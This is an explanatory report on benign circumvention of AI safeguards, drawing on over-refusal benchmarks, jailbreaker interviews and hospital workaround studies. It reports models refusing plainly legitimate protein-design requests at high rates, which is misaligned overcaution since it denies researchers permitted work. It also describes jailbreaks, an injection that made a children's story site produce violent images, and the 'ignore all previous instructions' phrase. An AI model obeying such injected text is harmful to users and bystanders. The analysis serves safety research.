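# When benign circumvention of AI safeguards erodes the safeguards themselves

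## What is benign circumvention of an AI safeguard, and why is it common?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI system to cause harm. Companies that make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use safeguards to block requests for help with weapons, computer break-ins, fraud and much else. *Circumvention* means getting a result that a safeguard exists to prevent, without changing the safeguard or obtaining permission. The best-known form is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. Circumvention is *benign* when the person doing it intends no harm. A novelist may want a convincing poisoning scene, a biologist may want an answer about a harmless protein after a filter blocked the question, and a hobbyist may only want to see whether a trick works.

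A single benign circumvention may do no damage, but many of them together could weaken the safeguards against the few people who do mean harm. Hospitals face a similar concern with what researchers call workarounds, which are informal practices for getting a task done when the official procedure obstructs it.

### The layers of safeguard

A request to a commercial AI model usually goes through more than one safeguard. The innermost is the model's own trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain kinds of request, and the model later declines such requests based on their wording and whatever else the user has written.

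Many developers surround their models with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as risky. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says on its support pages that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of its 2026 models. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, developers decide which content is "in scope" and then tune the classifier to avoid both flagging out-of-scope content and missing in-scope content. A vaccine researcher's request may be harmless but still in scope, so a classifier that blocks it is working as designed. The developer would not count that block as an error, but it is a false positive if the term covers any harmless request that a safeguard blocks.

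Developers also block some probably harmless requests on purpose, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "deliberately more conservative" when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and accepted that its safeguards could catch some legitimate scientific and security work.

A system may pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. Blocked queries to Fable 5 initially went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and unjustified blocks, so the average share of sessions with false positives can't be higher. But it is an average over all users, and the rate among biologists or security engineers could be far higher. According to Anthropic's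 *Redeploying Fable 5*, a later classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Account enforcement acts on users rather than individual requests. A provider reviews usage records, mostly with automated tools, and warns, restricts or bans users whose conversations show a pattern of misuse. Its effectiveness is limited by how well the provider can identify misuse in those records.

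Another safeguard applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Before taking a risky step, the agent asks the user to approve it. These permission prompts guard against the agent's mistakes and against instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or document, but only if the user reads the prompts.

### Clarifying and circumventing

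A user who gets an answer after a refusal may have clarified the request rather than circumvented a safeguard. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous and gets an evasive reply. She adds, truthfully, that she works on a hospital ward and is checking a patient's chart, and the model answers. She has supplied a fact that is relevant to the decision, and the outcome is the one the developer wanted.

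A novelist wants a model to write a scene in which a character prepares a poison. If he explains this and accepts whatever the model writes, he is clarifying his request. If he disguises the request so that neither the model nor a classifier detects its subject, he is circumventing the safeguard, though benignly, because his purpose is honest.

A security tester might also tell the model that the owner of a computer system has authorized her to probe it when the owner has not. An authorized tester might type exactly the same sentence, so hers is circumvention only because it is false. She may still mean no harm. Perhaps she expects to get permission next week and wants to start early.

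The programmer's case is harder to classify. He tires of approving an agent's every step and switches off the permission prompts, deceiving nobody. If the tool's maker offers that setting and the machine is his own, he has used a permission he already had and, strictly speaking, has circumvented nothing. If his employer requires the prompts, he has circumvented a rule that still applies. The protection is gone either way, so his case belongs with the novelist's and the tester's in a discussion of what happens to safeguards over time.

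The nurse is telling the truth and the tester is not, but both can make the same claims, and a chatbot usually cannot check them. A safeguard that never accepts such claims will block the nurse, while one that always accepts them will let through anyone willing to lie. This is a large part of why safeguards are hard to set well and why users are tempted to get around them.

### Three meanings of "benign"

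"Benign" can describe a person's intent, the model's output, or the consequences. Often all three are benign, but the interesting cases are those in which only one or two are.

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed people who provoke language models into misbehaving. They classified the harms that came up by whether the user sought them and whether they affected the user or someone else. One interviewee, with no harmful intent, described some ordinary troubles to a counselling model he was trying out and got a reply suggesting that he kill himself. Another had found a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. He explained to an acquaintance how an outsider could slip instructions into it, the acquaintance tried, and the site began to produce pictures of people with their heads cut off. Neither seems to have wanted to upset children,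 but the site was made for them. The same interviewee saw no problem with a rude answer that only the person who provoked it would see, but thought an attack became a problem when it had effects beyond the attacker's own screen.

People also get models to produce dangerous content as a game. Interviewees mentioned one in which the player tries to get a recipe for methamphetamine, with no plans to make any. Whether the recipe leads to harm depends on whether it is correct and who else reads it, which the player's intentions don't determine.

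Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, defend a practice that they think has good consequences. A social-media user suspects that an account spreading propaganda is a bot, and replies telling it to ignore its instructions and give a cupcake recipe. If it does, other readers can see that the account is a bot. Their only example is a widely shared screenshot that they label unverified, and they concede that a bot able to resist the trick would look more human. They call the practice jailbreaking, but the overridden instructions belong to a propagandist and protect nobody from harm, so the user has not circumvented a safeguard in the sense defined above. The user is still using an attacker's technique, though with a public-spirited aim and a harmless result.

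In this report, "benign" describes the intent behind a circumvention. If it meant "free of bad consequences", then by definition benign circumvention could not erode safeguards.

### Why most blocked people are harmless

Harmful requests are probably a tiny share of what people ask AI models, and that alone strongly affects who runs into the safeguards. The numbers that follow are invented to show how this works.

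Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of the rest.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 994,900 |

Of the roughly 5,100 blocked requests, fewer than 2% are harmful. For every harmful request the classifier stops, it stops more than fifty harmless ones. Put generally, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *w* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then

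share of blocked requests that are harmful = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*w*).

When *h* is very small, the mix of harmless and harmful requests among those blocked depends almost entirely on *w*. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would hardly change it. Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks tenfold, to 0.05%, would still leave about 500 harmless requests blocked against 95 harmful ones. The two numbers would be equal only if the classifier wrongly blocked about one harmless request in 10,500. A developer who adopts a safety margin chooses a higher *w*, which increases the share of blocked requests that are harmless.

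This result depends on harmful requests being rare. If they made up 1% of requests, the same classifier would block 9,500 of them and 4,950 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the blocked requests would be harmful. These figures may be more accurate for a few topics that attract attackers.

A blocked request is not yet a circumvented safeguard, so one more invented number is necessary. Return to the original example and suppose that everyone behind the 95 harmful requests looks for a way round, while only one in ten of the harmless senders bothers. That makes 95 harmful attempts and about 500 benign ones. Even with attackers ten times as persistent, more than four attempts in five come from people who mean no harm. (Success is another matter. A determined attacker will presumably keep trying for longer.)

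### How often models refuse harmless requests

Rates of wrongful blocking in ordinary use are hard to find because developers hold the records. Outside researchers instead measure over-refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. They collect prompts of this kind and count the refusals. The results apply only to the chosen prompts and cannot be used as the *w* of everyday traffic.

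*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of this kind and is now mostly of historical interest. It used a lightly restricted model to write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each into five that only sounded harmful. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. The resulting set has 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 harder ones that several leading models had refused, plus 600 truly harmful prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that the two rankings agreed exactly). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar trade-off between versions. The January 2024 version refused 13% of the hard harmless prompts, down from 57% for the March 2023 version, but it refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

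Despite that correlation, the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones varies by model. Cui and colleagues also instructed four models to be safe as well as helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused around 20% more of the harmful prompts but only about 10% more of the harmless ones.

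By 2025 some models had become much better at simple cases. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight models on 340 safe prompts, such as a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Counting partial refusals, DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. DeepSeek-Coder, a model for programmers, refused about 21%. For Qwen2-VL, which handles images as well as text, the paper gives both 27.4% and 57.2%, and its breakdown by prompt type fits the lower figure. The weaker models did worst on prompts involving fiction, such as role play in imaginary worlds or a request for Harry Potter's social security number.

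In a test by Yuan and colleagues, models complied with fewer safe prompts as conversations got longer. The test used 30 scenarios, such as a debate in an ethics course or life in a magical civilization, with 20 prompts each, all of them safe within the scenario. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of the prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty. Qwen2-VL went from just under 40% to 27%. Part of this decline may come from the set-up. The models saw the description of the scenario only at the first turn, and after that they saw the new prompt and at most their own four latest answers, so a model that refused at turn 15 may no longer have had the facts that made the request safe. In an ordinary chat, the user's opening explanation usually stays in the model's context for longer. Many of the prompts would also be unsafe outside their scenario, so the test assumes that the user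 is telling the truth about the setting, which a real chatbot cannot know.

When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reword prompts automatically, an older Llama model's compliance with safe prompts rose from 86.8% to 97.5%, and its compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 28.5% to 32.0%. A user who rewords a refused question by hand is doing much the same thing. The rewording is clarification if it makes the request plainer and circumvention if it hides what the request is about. Both take little effort and are likely to work, which may help explain why people try again after a refusal.

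The newest measurement comes from biology. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or organism under the tightest controls. In May 2026 they gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. They designed the human-protein versions to be plainly legitimate research, but refusal rates on them ranged from 0% to 91.5%. Thirteen models refused 6% or less, while three refused more than half: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (91.5%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (76.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (57.9%).

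Refusing more often did not improve detection of dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the human-protein prompts, less than half the rate of Opus 4.7, and both models refused every prompt about the most tightly controlled targets. Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused 3.0% of the human-protein prompts and 81.7% of the tightly controlled ones. Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7 both refused all of a separate set of 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. At least on these tasks, a model can evidently refuse the worst requests without refusing most of the harmless ones. These results call for caution because all the authors work at one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and because even their prompts about controlled targets come with a legitimate research purpose, so it is debatable how many of those a model should refuse.

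Weidener and colleagues also found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy as the reason, which they interpret as a sign of a filter rather than a model weighing each case. In a smaller test, they varied the standing instructions to five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. This contrast suggests that on some systems a user's honest explanation of their purpose changes little, although the test varied standing instructions rather than users' explanations. A biologist refused by such a system can give up, switch to another provider, or look for a way around the safeguard.

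Some users will not want to give up after a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on styles of refusal, direct refusals drew the most negative reactions. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* that frequent false refusals lead the public to "disdain the values alignment seeks to protect", where alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human values. This is a plausible conjecture, but they tested models, not the public.

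### What people who get round safeguards want

Earlier interview research had found motives other than frustration. Inie and colleagues held 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They started with the most active participants in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, and asked each interviewee to suggest others. Nearly all the interviewees were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not, and four agreed to talk. The interviewees' jobs ranged from senior research scientist to keeping inventory at a cannabis farm.

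Most participants said they did it for fun. One replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Curiosity motivated much of the activity, and many participants were also worried about what the models might do and wanted to expose weaknesses before others built products on them. Some had professional reasons or hoped for a job, and many acknowledged that they liked the attention a good example got them online. Inie and colleagues called the activity "red teaming", after the military exercise in which one side plays the enemy, and included non-malicious intent in the definition.

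That definition rests on the participants' own account. Inie and colleagues studied only people who share their methods openly, and they acknowledge that an interviewee would be unlikely to confess to anything illegal. A fraudster would not have been in the sample, and people like the nurse or the biologist mostly would not have been either. The participants were enthusiasts looking for the limits of a new technology, and few of them had run into a safeguard while trying to do something else.

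Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 351 recalled a refusal, and 231 of them, about two thirds, had tried to get the chatbot to produce what it had refused. Grosse and Ebert put this at 28% of regular users. Of the 231, 129 were exploring the chatbot's capabilities and limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information, with some giving more than one reason. Two people wrote in other reasons. One was working on a book that contained a gory scene, and the other felt that the chatbot had misread the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong".

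The survey is too broad to measure circumvention because it covered any attempt to get a refused output. A nurse who truthfully explained her job would count the same as a novelist who disguised his request. The survey is also too vague to measure benign intent, since "specific information" could describe what either a biologist or a poisoner wanted.

Role players are another group. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role play with chatbots, found that complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much. Some of the frustrated users, who wanted a better story, asked on Reddit how to get past the filters, and others explained how. Filters on sexual content exist partly to protect children, so whether this evasion is benign depends partly on the users' ages, which a forum post does not establish.

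Nobody appears to have counted how much circumvention is benign. Developers have records of what users typed, but only the users know what they intended. We can only infer from the arithmetic, the survey and the interviews that a majority, probably a large one, mean no harm. The survey may undercount users who do mean harm, since they are the least likely to answer a questionnaire honestly.

### Four routes to erosion

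Circumventing safeguards with harmless intent could still harm them in four ways. First, evasion may become normal, so that people no longer think they need a reason to get around a safeguard. Second, individuals may move on from small, harmless evasions to harmful acts. Third, methods that well-meaning users find may spread to people who mean harm. Fourth, the safeguards and their monitoring may get worse, as developers respond to each evasion with a blunter filter and harmless attempts crowd the records they search for real attacks.

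## What do studies of hospital staff show about working around safety technology?

Hospital nurses who give medicines are among the most closely studied users of workarounds. Many hospitals require them to scan barcodes before each dose because colleagues are much less likely to catch a mistake made at the bedside than one made earlier, when a doctor writes the order or a pharmacist fills it.

### How the barcode check works

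The nurse scans her badge to open the system, then collects the medicines and compares their labels with the patient's electronic medication record. At the bedside she scans the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband, gives the medicine and documents it. The software compares the scans with the doctor's order to help her confirm that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are all correct.

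If something doesn't match, the system alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and enter a reason. The nurse can also override the check when a barcode will not scan. The hospital allows these overrides on purpose, and the system logs each one.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five American hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and managers, sat in on meetings, helped one hospital list the ways its process could fail, and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the medicine. In one, they documented a dose before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, they changed a step or added one. Some nurses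 scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package in the dose, which hides the mistake if another package holds something different. Others muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients, or left a bulky computer cart in the corridor, where they could not see its warnings.

Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 types of cause for the workarounds. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. A pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40-milligram tablet. Some barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. Most workarounds had many possible causes. The researchers linked giving a medicine without scanning it to 19 of the 31, so better batteries would have addressed only one of them.

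None of the workarounds they identified was malicious.

### Records of checks that never took place

In one workaround in the American study, staff printed extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to carts, doorjambs, supply cupboards and clipboards. Some nurses wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves. Staff could then scan a copy instead of the wristband, without going to the patient.

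Suppose a nurse has copies of the barcodes for the patients in rooms 4 and 5 on her cart. She scans the medicine and the copied barcode for room 4, then walks into room 5 by mistake. The software gives no alert because the medicine and the barcode match. The log shows that she identified the right patient, although she scanned only the copy on her cart.

Scanning a copied barcode is worse for the hospital than openly skipping the scan. A nurse who skips the wristband has to override the check and enter a reason, and managers can add up the reasons. In the month that Koppel and colleagues analysed, staff reported a missing or unreadable wristband 3,631 times. Managers can see from a count like that that the hospital needs better wristbands. A scan of a copied barcode looks like any other successful scan in the log, so managers can't see that anything needs fixing.

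Other workarounds also produce false records. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) observed nurses who gave medicines early and signed for them later, once the electronic record would accept the entry. The nurses warned one another informally so that nobody would give a second dose. Staff responsible for the software acknowledged that the times it recorded did not always match what had happened on the ward. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, an earlier review of 58 studies by Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), describes midwives at two British hospitals who secretly gave breastfed babies bottles of artificial milk at night. Hospital policy allowed feeding from a cup, so the midwives called the bottle a special "cup feed".

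### Do workarounds lead to medication errors?

Koppel and colleagues did not measure how often nurses used workarounds or whether patients came to harm. A Dutch team later counted workarounds and errors. For *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), three pharmacy students trained as observers followed 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. They recorded 5,793 administrations of medicine to 1,230 patients. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) analysed the same observations in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* to find out when workarounds were most common.

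The observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of the administrations. (The abstract of the 2018 paper gives 66% for the same observations.) Koppel and colleagues had found overrides in 10.3% of 307,698 administrations. The two figures come from different countries and decades, and they measure different things. The Dutch observers could see nurses skip steps that would never appear in an override log.

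Workarounds were associated with errors, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). After the researchers adjusted statistically for other differences they had recorded, the odds of an error (the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error) were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. The probability itself may rise less than threefold. If, hypothetically, 10% of administrations without a workaround contained an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply errors in about 25% of those with one.

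That association does not prove that workarounds caused the errors. The researchers observed what nurses chose to do, and nurses may choose workarounds in the same situations where errors are likely anyway. A nurse with too many patients may skip scans and also forget doses, and she might have forgotten the doses even if she had scanned everything else. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that observers record, and they cannot record how tired a nurse is or how often people interrupt her. A trial that randomly assigned nurses to use workarounds would show whether workarounds cause errors, but no hospital would allow it.

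Most of the errors (78%) were omissions, in which the patient did not get an ordered dose. Another 8% were drugs that no doctor had ordered, and 6% were wrong doses. Bedside scanning mainly protects against giving the wrong drug or treating the wrong patient. It does little to prevent omissions, because a nurse can't scan a dose they never pick up, so the odds ratio mostly concerns errors that scanning was unlikely to prevent. A single problem may also cause both the workaround and the omission. For example, if a medicine is missing from the ward, the nurse has nothing to scan or give.

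Few of the 58 studies in Debono and colleagues' 2013 review measured the effects of workarounds. One found that nurses who did not check a patient's identity made more errors with intravenous medicines. None measured a benefit to patient safety from workarounds, although several suggested there might be one. The evidence is good enough to treat workarounds as a warning sign, but not to estimate how many errors a hospital would avoid by stopping them.

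In the Dutch data, workarounds were more common when nurses had more patients. About 45% of medication administrations involved a workaround when the ward had five or fewer patients per nurse, compared with about 85% when it had six or more. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 5.61, although the confidence interval was wide, from 2.90 to 10.83. Workarounds were also more common in the evening than in the morning. Nurses with more than two years' experience used them about as often as newer nurses.

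Workload is a plausible explanation for this pattern, because scanning takes time. But each hospital used software from a different vendor, and the average number of patients per nurse ranged from four at one hospital to seven at another, so part of the difference may come from the hospitals or their software rather than from how busy the nurses were.

### Overriding alerts

Most overrides in the American records probably happened because staff could not complete a scan, not because a nurse ignored a warning about the wrong drug. Staff gave a reason for 31,772 overrides of medication checks, and for 24,620 of these the only reason was that the barcode would not scan. They overrode the patient check on 4.2% of 142,203 occasions, mostly because of problems with wristbands or failing equipment.

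The same systems also caught real mistakes. Over a later year-long period, the four hospitals recorded 23,828 alerts that apparently led staff to switch to a different medicine or patient, almost four for every thousand scans. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in the one month that Koppel and colleagues analysed. A nurse would have used the override to get past a bad barcode far more often than she saw an alert that stopped a mistake.

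Staff can learn from this imbalance to pay less attention. Koppel and colleagues found scanners that beeped after most functions, so nurses confused the error beep with the beep for a successful scan, or ignored both. In *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick*, Thompson, Khalid and colleagues interviewed a nurse whose patients' monitors had lost their connection to the central display. She had to walk to each room to find out why an alarm was sounding, and the patients were fine. After enough false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which clinicians call alarm fatigue.

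An override can also become standard procedure. Another interviewee cited a 2017 death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The hospital's electronic medicine cabinets had persistent technical problems, and the unit made overriding them official practice. A nurse using the override had to choose from an ambiguous list of drugs. She took a powerful paralytic instead of the intended sedative, and the patient died. The case shows how a group can come to accept a departure from a safety rule, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, though one death cannot show how often such overrides do harm.

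Staff sometimes work around an alert because of how it makes them look. At one of the two Australian hospitals in Debono and colleagues' 2025 paper, the software showed a warning beside a patient's name when a medicine was late, and anyone on the ward could work out which nurse was responsible. Nurses said the warnings made them feel they had failed. Some marked late medicines as "delayed", which removed the warning without getting the medicine to the patient any sooner. At the other hospital, the warning appeared only inside the patient's record, and a team shared the work. Nurses there mostly saw the warning as a useful reminder.

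### Shared passwords and defeated timeouts

Barcode checks protect patients from accidents, but passwords and automatic logouts also have to protect them from people who want to read or alter records without permission. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports on interviews and observations with hundreds of medical workers and 19 computer specialists and managers. It describes passwords on sticky notes throughout medication rooms. Entire units shared one password for a device and taped it to the machine. In some emergency departments, staff had written the code for a locked supply room on its door so that colleagues who forgot it could still get emergency supplies. One software vendor handed out monitor stickers on which users could write their username and password.

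Staff also defeated timeouts, which log a user out after a period of inactivity. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that detected whether someone was near a computer. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Clinicians elsewhere left their sessions open for the next person as a "professional courtesy", sometimes during security training.

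These habits were a response to real delays. One physician's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging in again took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. But an open session can endanger patients even if no intruder finds it. Earlier research had documented doctors ordering medicines for the wrong patient because a colleague had left another patient's record on the screen.

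Koppel and colleagues concluded that such workarounds were the norm and often "taught as correct practice". They did not count how many staff shared passwords, so "norm" is their judgment from many sites. If they are right, new employees learn the workaround as part of the job and may never see anyone follow the rule.

They also mention a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports, but they do not say how the technician got the PIN. The technician probably worked at Perry Hospital in Georgia. According to the Associated Press (2014), prosecutors said that a technician there entered nearly 1,300 negative mammogram results between January 2009 and April 2010 for images no radiologist had reviewed. Ten of the results were actually positive, and two of those ten patients died, though it is unclear whether cancer was the cause. According to a later Associated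 Press (2014) story on two civil suits, she used doctors' logins and falsified the results to avoid the paperwork a radiologist's review would have required. She pleaded guilty to reckless conduct and computer forgery. The court sentenced her to up to six months in a detention center and ten years' probation, during which she could not work in health care, according to The Vindicator's *MAMMOGRAMS Former Ga. tech falsified reports*.

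If the doctors had shared their logins to save time, as staff did at many of the hospitals in the password study, then a harmless habit let her forge their approval. The case illustrates that danger but doesn't prove that she got in through a shared login. Using a doctor's identity also helped her hide what she did, because the records named the doctor. According to AuntMinnie's *Hospital to retake 900 mammograms due to employee error*, staff became suspicious when they found a mammogram report that a doctor had apparently signed while out of the office.

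The technician's motive was close to the nurses'. Her lawyer said that she was overwhelmed and began entering negative results when she fell behind. She may not have wanted anyone to be hurt. But a nurse who scans a copied barcode usually believes that she has the right patient, whereas the technician had no grounds for telling hundreds of women that their results were clear. If "benign" means only that no one intended harm, it is hard to separate the two cases, because that definition leaves out recklessness.

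### How staff justify workarounds

The 2025 Australian study gives the most detailed account of how nurses explain their workarounds. Debono and colleagues observed 91 full or partial shifts on six wards and also held interviews and focus groups. Nurses often justified workarounds by saying that a good nurse is quick, keeps patients safe, adapts to their needs and helps colleagues.

Some nurses justified workarounds by weighing one risk against another. They left the computer cart outside the rooms of infectious patients because wheeling it in could spread resistant bacteria. That made medication errors more likely, so they added precautions, such as labelling the cups or having a colleague read out the record from the doorway. One nurse said that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous medicine, as the rules required, patients would die waiting for their doses. She was probably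 exaggerating, but she also said that a second nurse always went along for complex or dangerous medicines.

Other justifications are social. A nurse whose colleague signed as a witness without watching her give the medicine took it as a sign of respect, saying "they trust you, as an RN". Nurses who moved between wards followed the habits of each ward. The 2013 review also found that workarounds pass informally from senior to junior staff and become part of how a group works.

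Many of these nurses were uneasy about their workarounds, lowering their voices and calling them "naughty" or "dodgy". One said in an interview that she never used workarounds, although researchers had seen her use them and she agreed in a group discussion that they were a normal part of the job. Nurses also believed that managers tolerated workarounds until something went wrong and would then blame whoever had broken the rule. Such fears give staff a reason to keep quiet about the problems they work around, and are a reason to distrust surveys that rely on people to report how often they break rules.

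*Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* (Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 physicians, nine nurses and three technical staff in Germany and the United States. Staff shared logins because there were too few computers. One interviewee deliberately left details out of a patient's record when the patient was about to be admitted, expecting colleagues to document everything again. Others put off paperwork on stressful days to look after patients. The researchers chose people with experience of workarounds, so the interviews can explain the behaviour but not show how common it is.

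Clinicians object to some security measures more than others. Thompson and colleagues surveyed 303 clinicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada about different ways of logging in. Only 6% thought that tapping a badge got in the way of care, compared with 18% for passwords and 37% for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Even more, 43%, thought that having no login at all got in the way. The survey measured opinions rather than behaviour, but it suggests that many clinicians want protection and resent the delay of logging in.

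### How well the comparison with AI users holds

A programmer who approves an agent's every step without reading it is the AI user most like a nurse who scans a copied barcode. Permission prompts, like barcodes, protect mainly against mistakes, and they interrupt the work just as often. If the programmer clicks "approve" each time, the log will show that a person reviewed every action, though nobody did. When a filter blocks a biologist's legitimate question, she, like the nurses, has work to finish, finds the safeguard in her way, and believes that her own case is safe.

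Nurses learn workarounds from colleagues on the ward, and role players on Reddit teach one another how to get past a chatbot's filters. Their motives are less alike. In the British survey of chatbot users, people who had tried to get a refused answer mentioned exploration and entertainment about as often as a need for specific information, whereas nurses don't copy wristbands for entertainment. The hospital research therefore applies better to people who use AI for work than to hobbyists who enjoy getting around its safeguards.

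A nurse also usually understands what a check is for. She knows which medicines are dangerous and can be most careful with those, even if she sometimes judges wrongly. When a filter blocks a user's question, the user may not know what the developer was worried about, and so cannot tell whether the worry applies.

Workarounds in hospitals also cause harm differently from workarounds of AI safeguards. Each skipped barcode scan exposes one patient to a somewhat greater risk of accident. An AI filter on questions about dangerous pathogens exists because a few people might misuse the answers, and a biologist who gets around it for honest research is not misusing them. Any damage she does to the safeguard would come through other people, for instance if they copied her method or if the developer reacted by blocking more. So the Dutch finding that workarounds were associated with a threefold increase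 in the odds of error has no direct equivalent for most AI safeguards.

Passwords are a closer match to AI safeguards, because both have to keep out people with bad intentions. But anyone who walks past can use a password taped to a machine, whereas a novelist who disguises one request doesn't weaken the filter for others unless he tells them how he did it.

Hospital research also offers little evidence on whether harmless workarounds lead to malicious ones. Debono and colleagues excluded intentionally malicious violations from their 2013 review, so its 58 studies describe well-meaning staff and provide no basis for estimating how many people with bad intentions take advantage of the same habits.

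Finally, hospital staff have more reason than anonymous AI users to avoid workarounds. Hospitals train their staff, log their actions by name and can discipline them, while an AI company may know little more about a user than an email address and a payment card. The evidence on whether accountability helps is mixed. According to a 2023 review, *Factors contributing to healthcare professionals’ adaptive capacity with hospital standardization*, some staff follow rules to avoid reprimands and lawsuits, but in one study monitoring and the threat of punishment had no effect on whether physicians complied. The Dutch nurses were trained employees with an observer standing beside them, and they still used workarounds in most of the administrations.

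## How does breaking a safety rule become normal?

Overriding the medicine cabinet had become official practice in the Vanderbilt hospital unit where a patient died. Diane Vaughan developed her account of how a group reaches that point by studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

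### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint between segments with a pair of rubber O-rings. The second ring was a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas from the burning fuel to touch the rings.

After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into one of the primary O-rings. Engineers looked for a cause, thought they had fixed it, and judged the damage acceptable. The rings showed no damage after the next flight, which seemed to prove the engineers right. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) calls this first acceptance the critical decision because it became the precedent for later ones.

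Two more O-rings came back eroded in February 1984. Thiokol had calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still held pressure, so the margin was 0.005 inches. Engineers had once expected no damage, but on the basis of these figures NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

Vaughan told Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Damage became more frequent and spread to other parts, although the 1981 burn remained the deepest on any first ring recovered from the joints between segments. Those joints had a problem on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of all missions from 1984. The likely reason is that technicians had raised the air pressure in a safety check for leaks, and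 the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The Commission listed damage or heating somewhere in the boosters' seals on eight of the nine flights in 1985. After one of them, inspectors found erosion on a backup ring, which meant that the ring in front of it had failed. According to the Commission, booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy then imposed a formal constraint on launches and regularly waived it.

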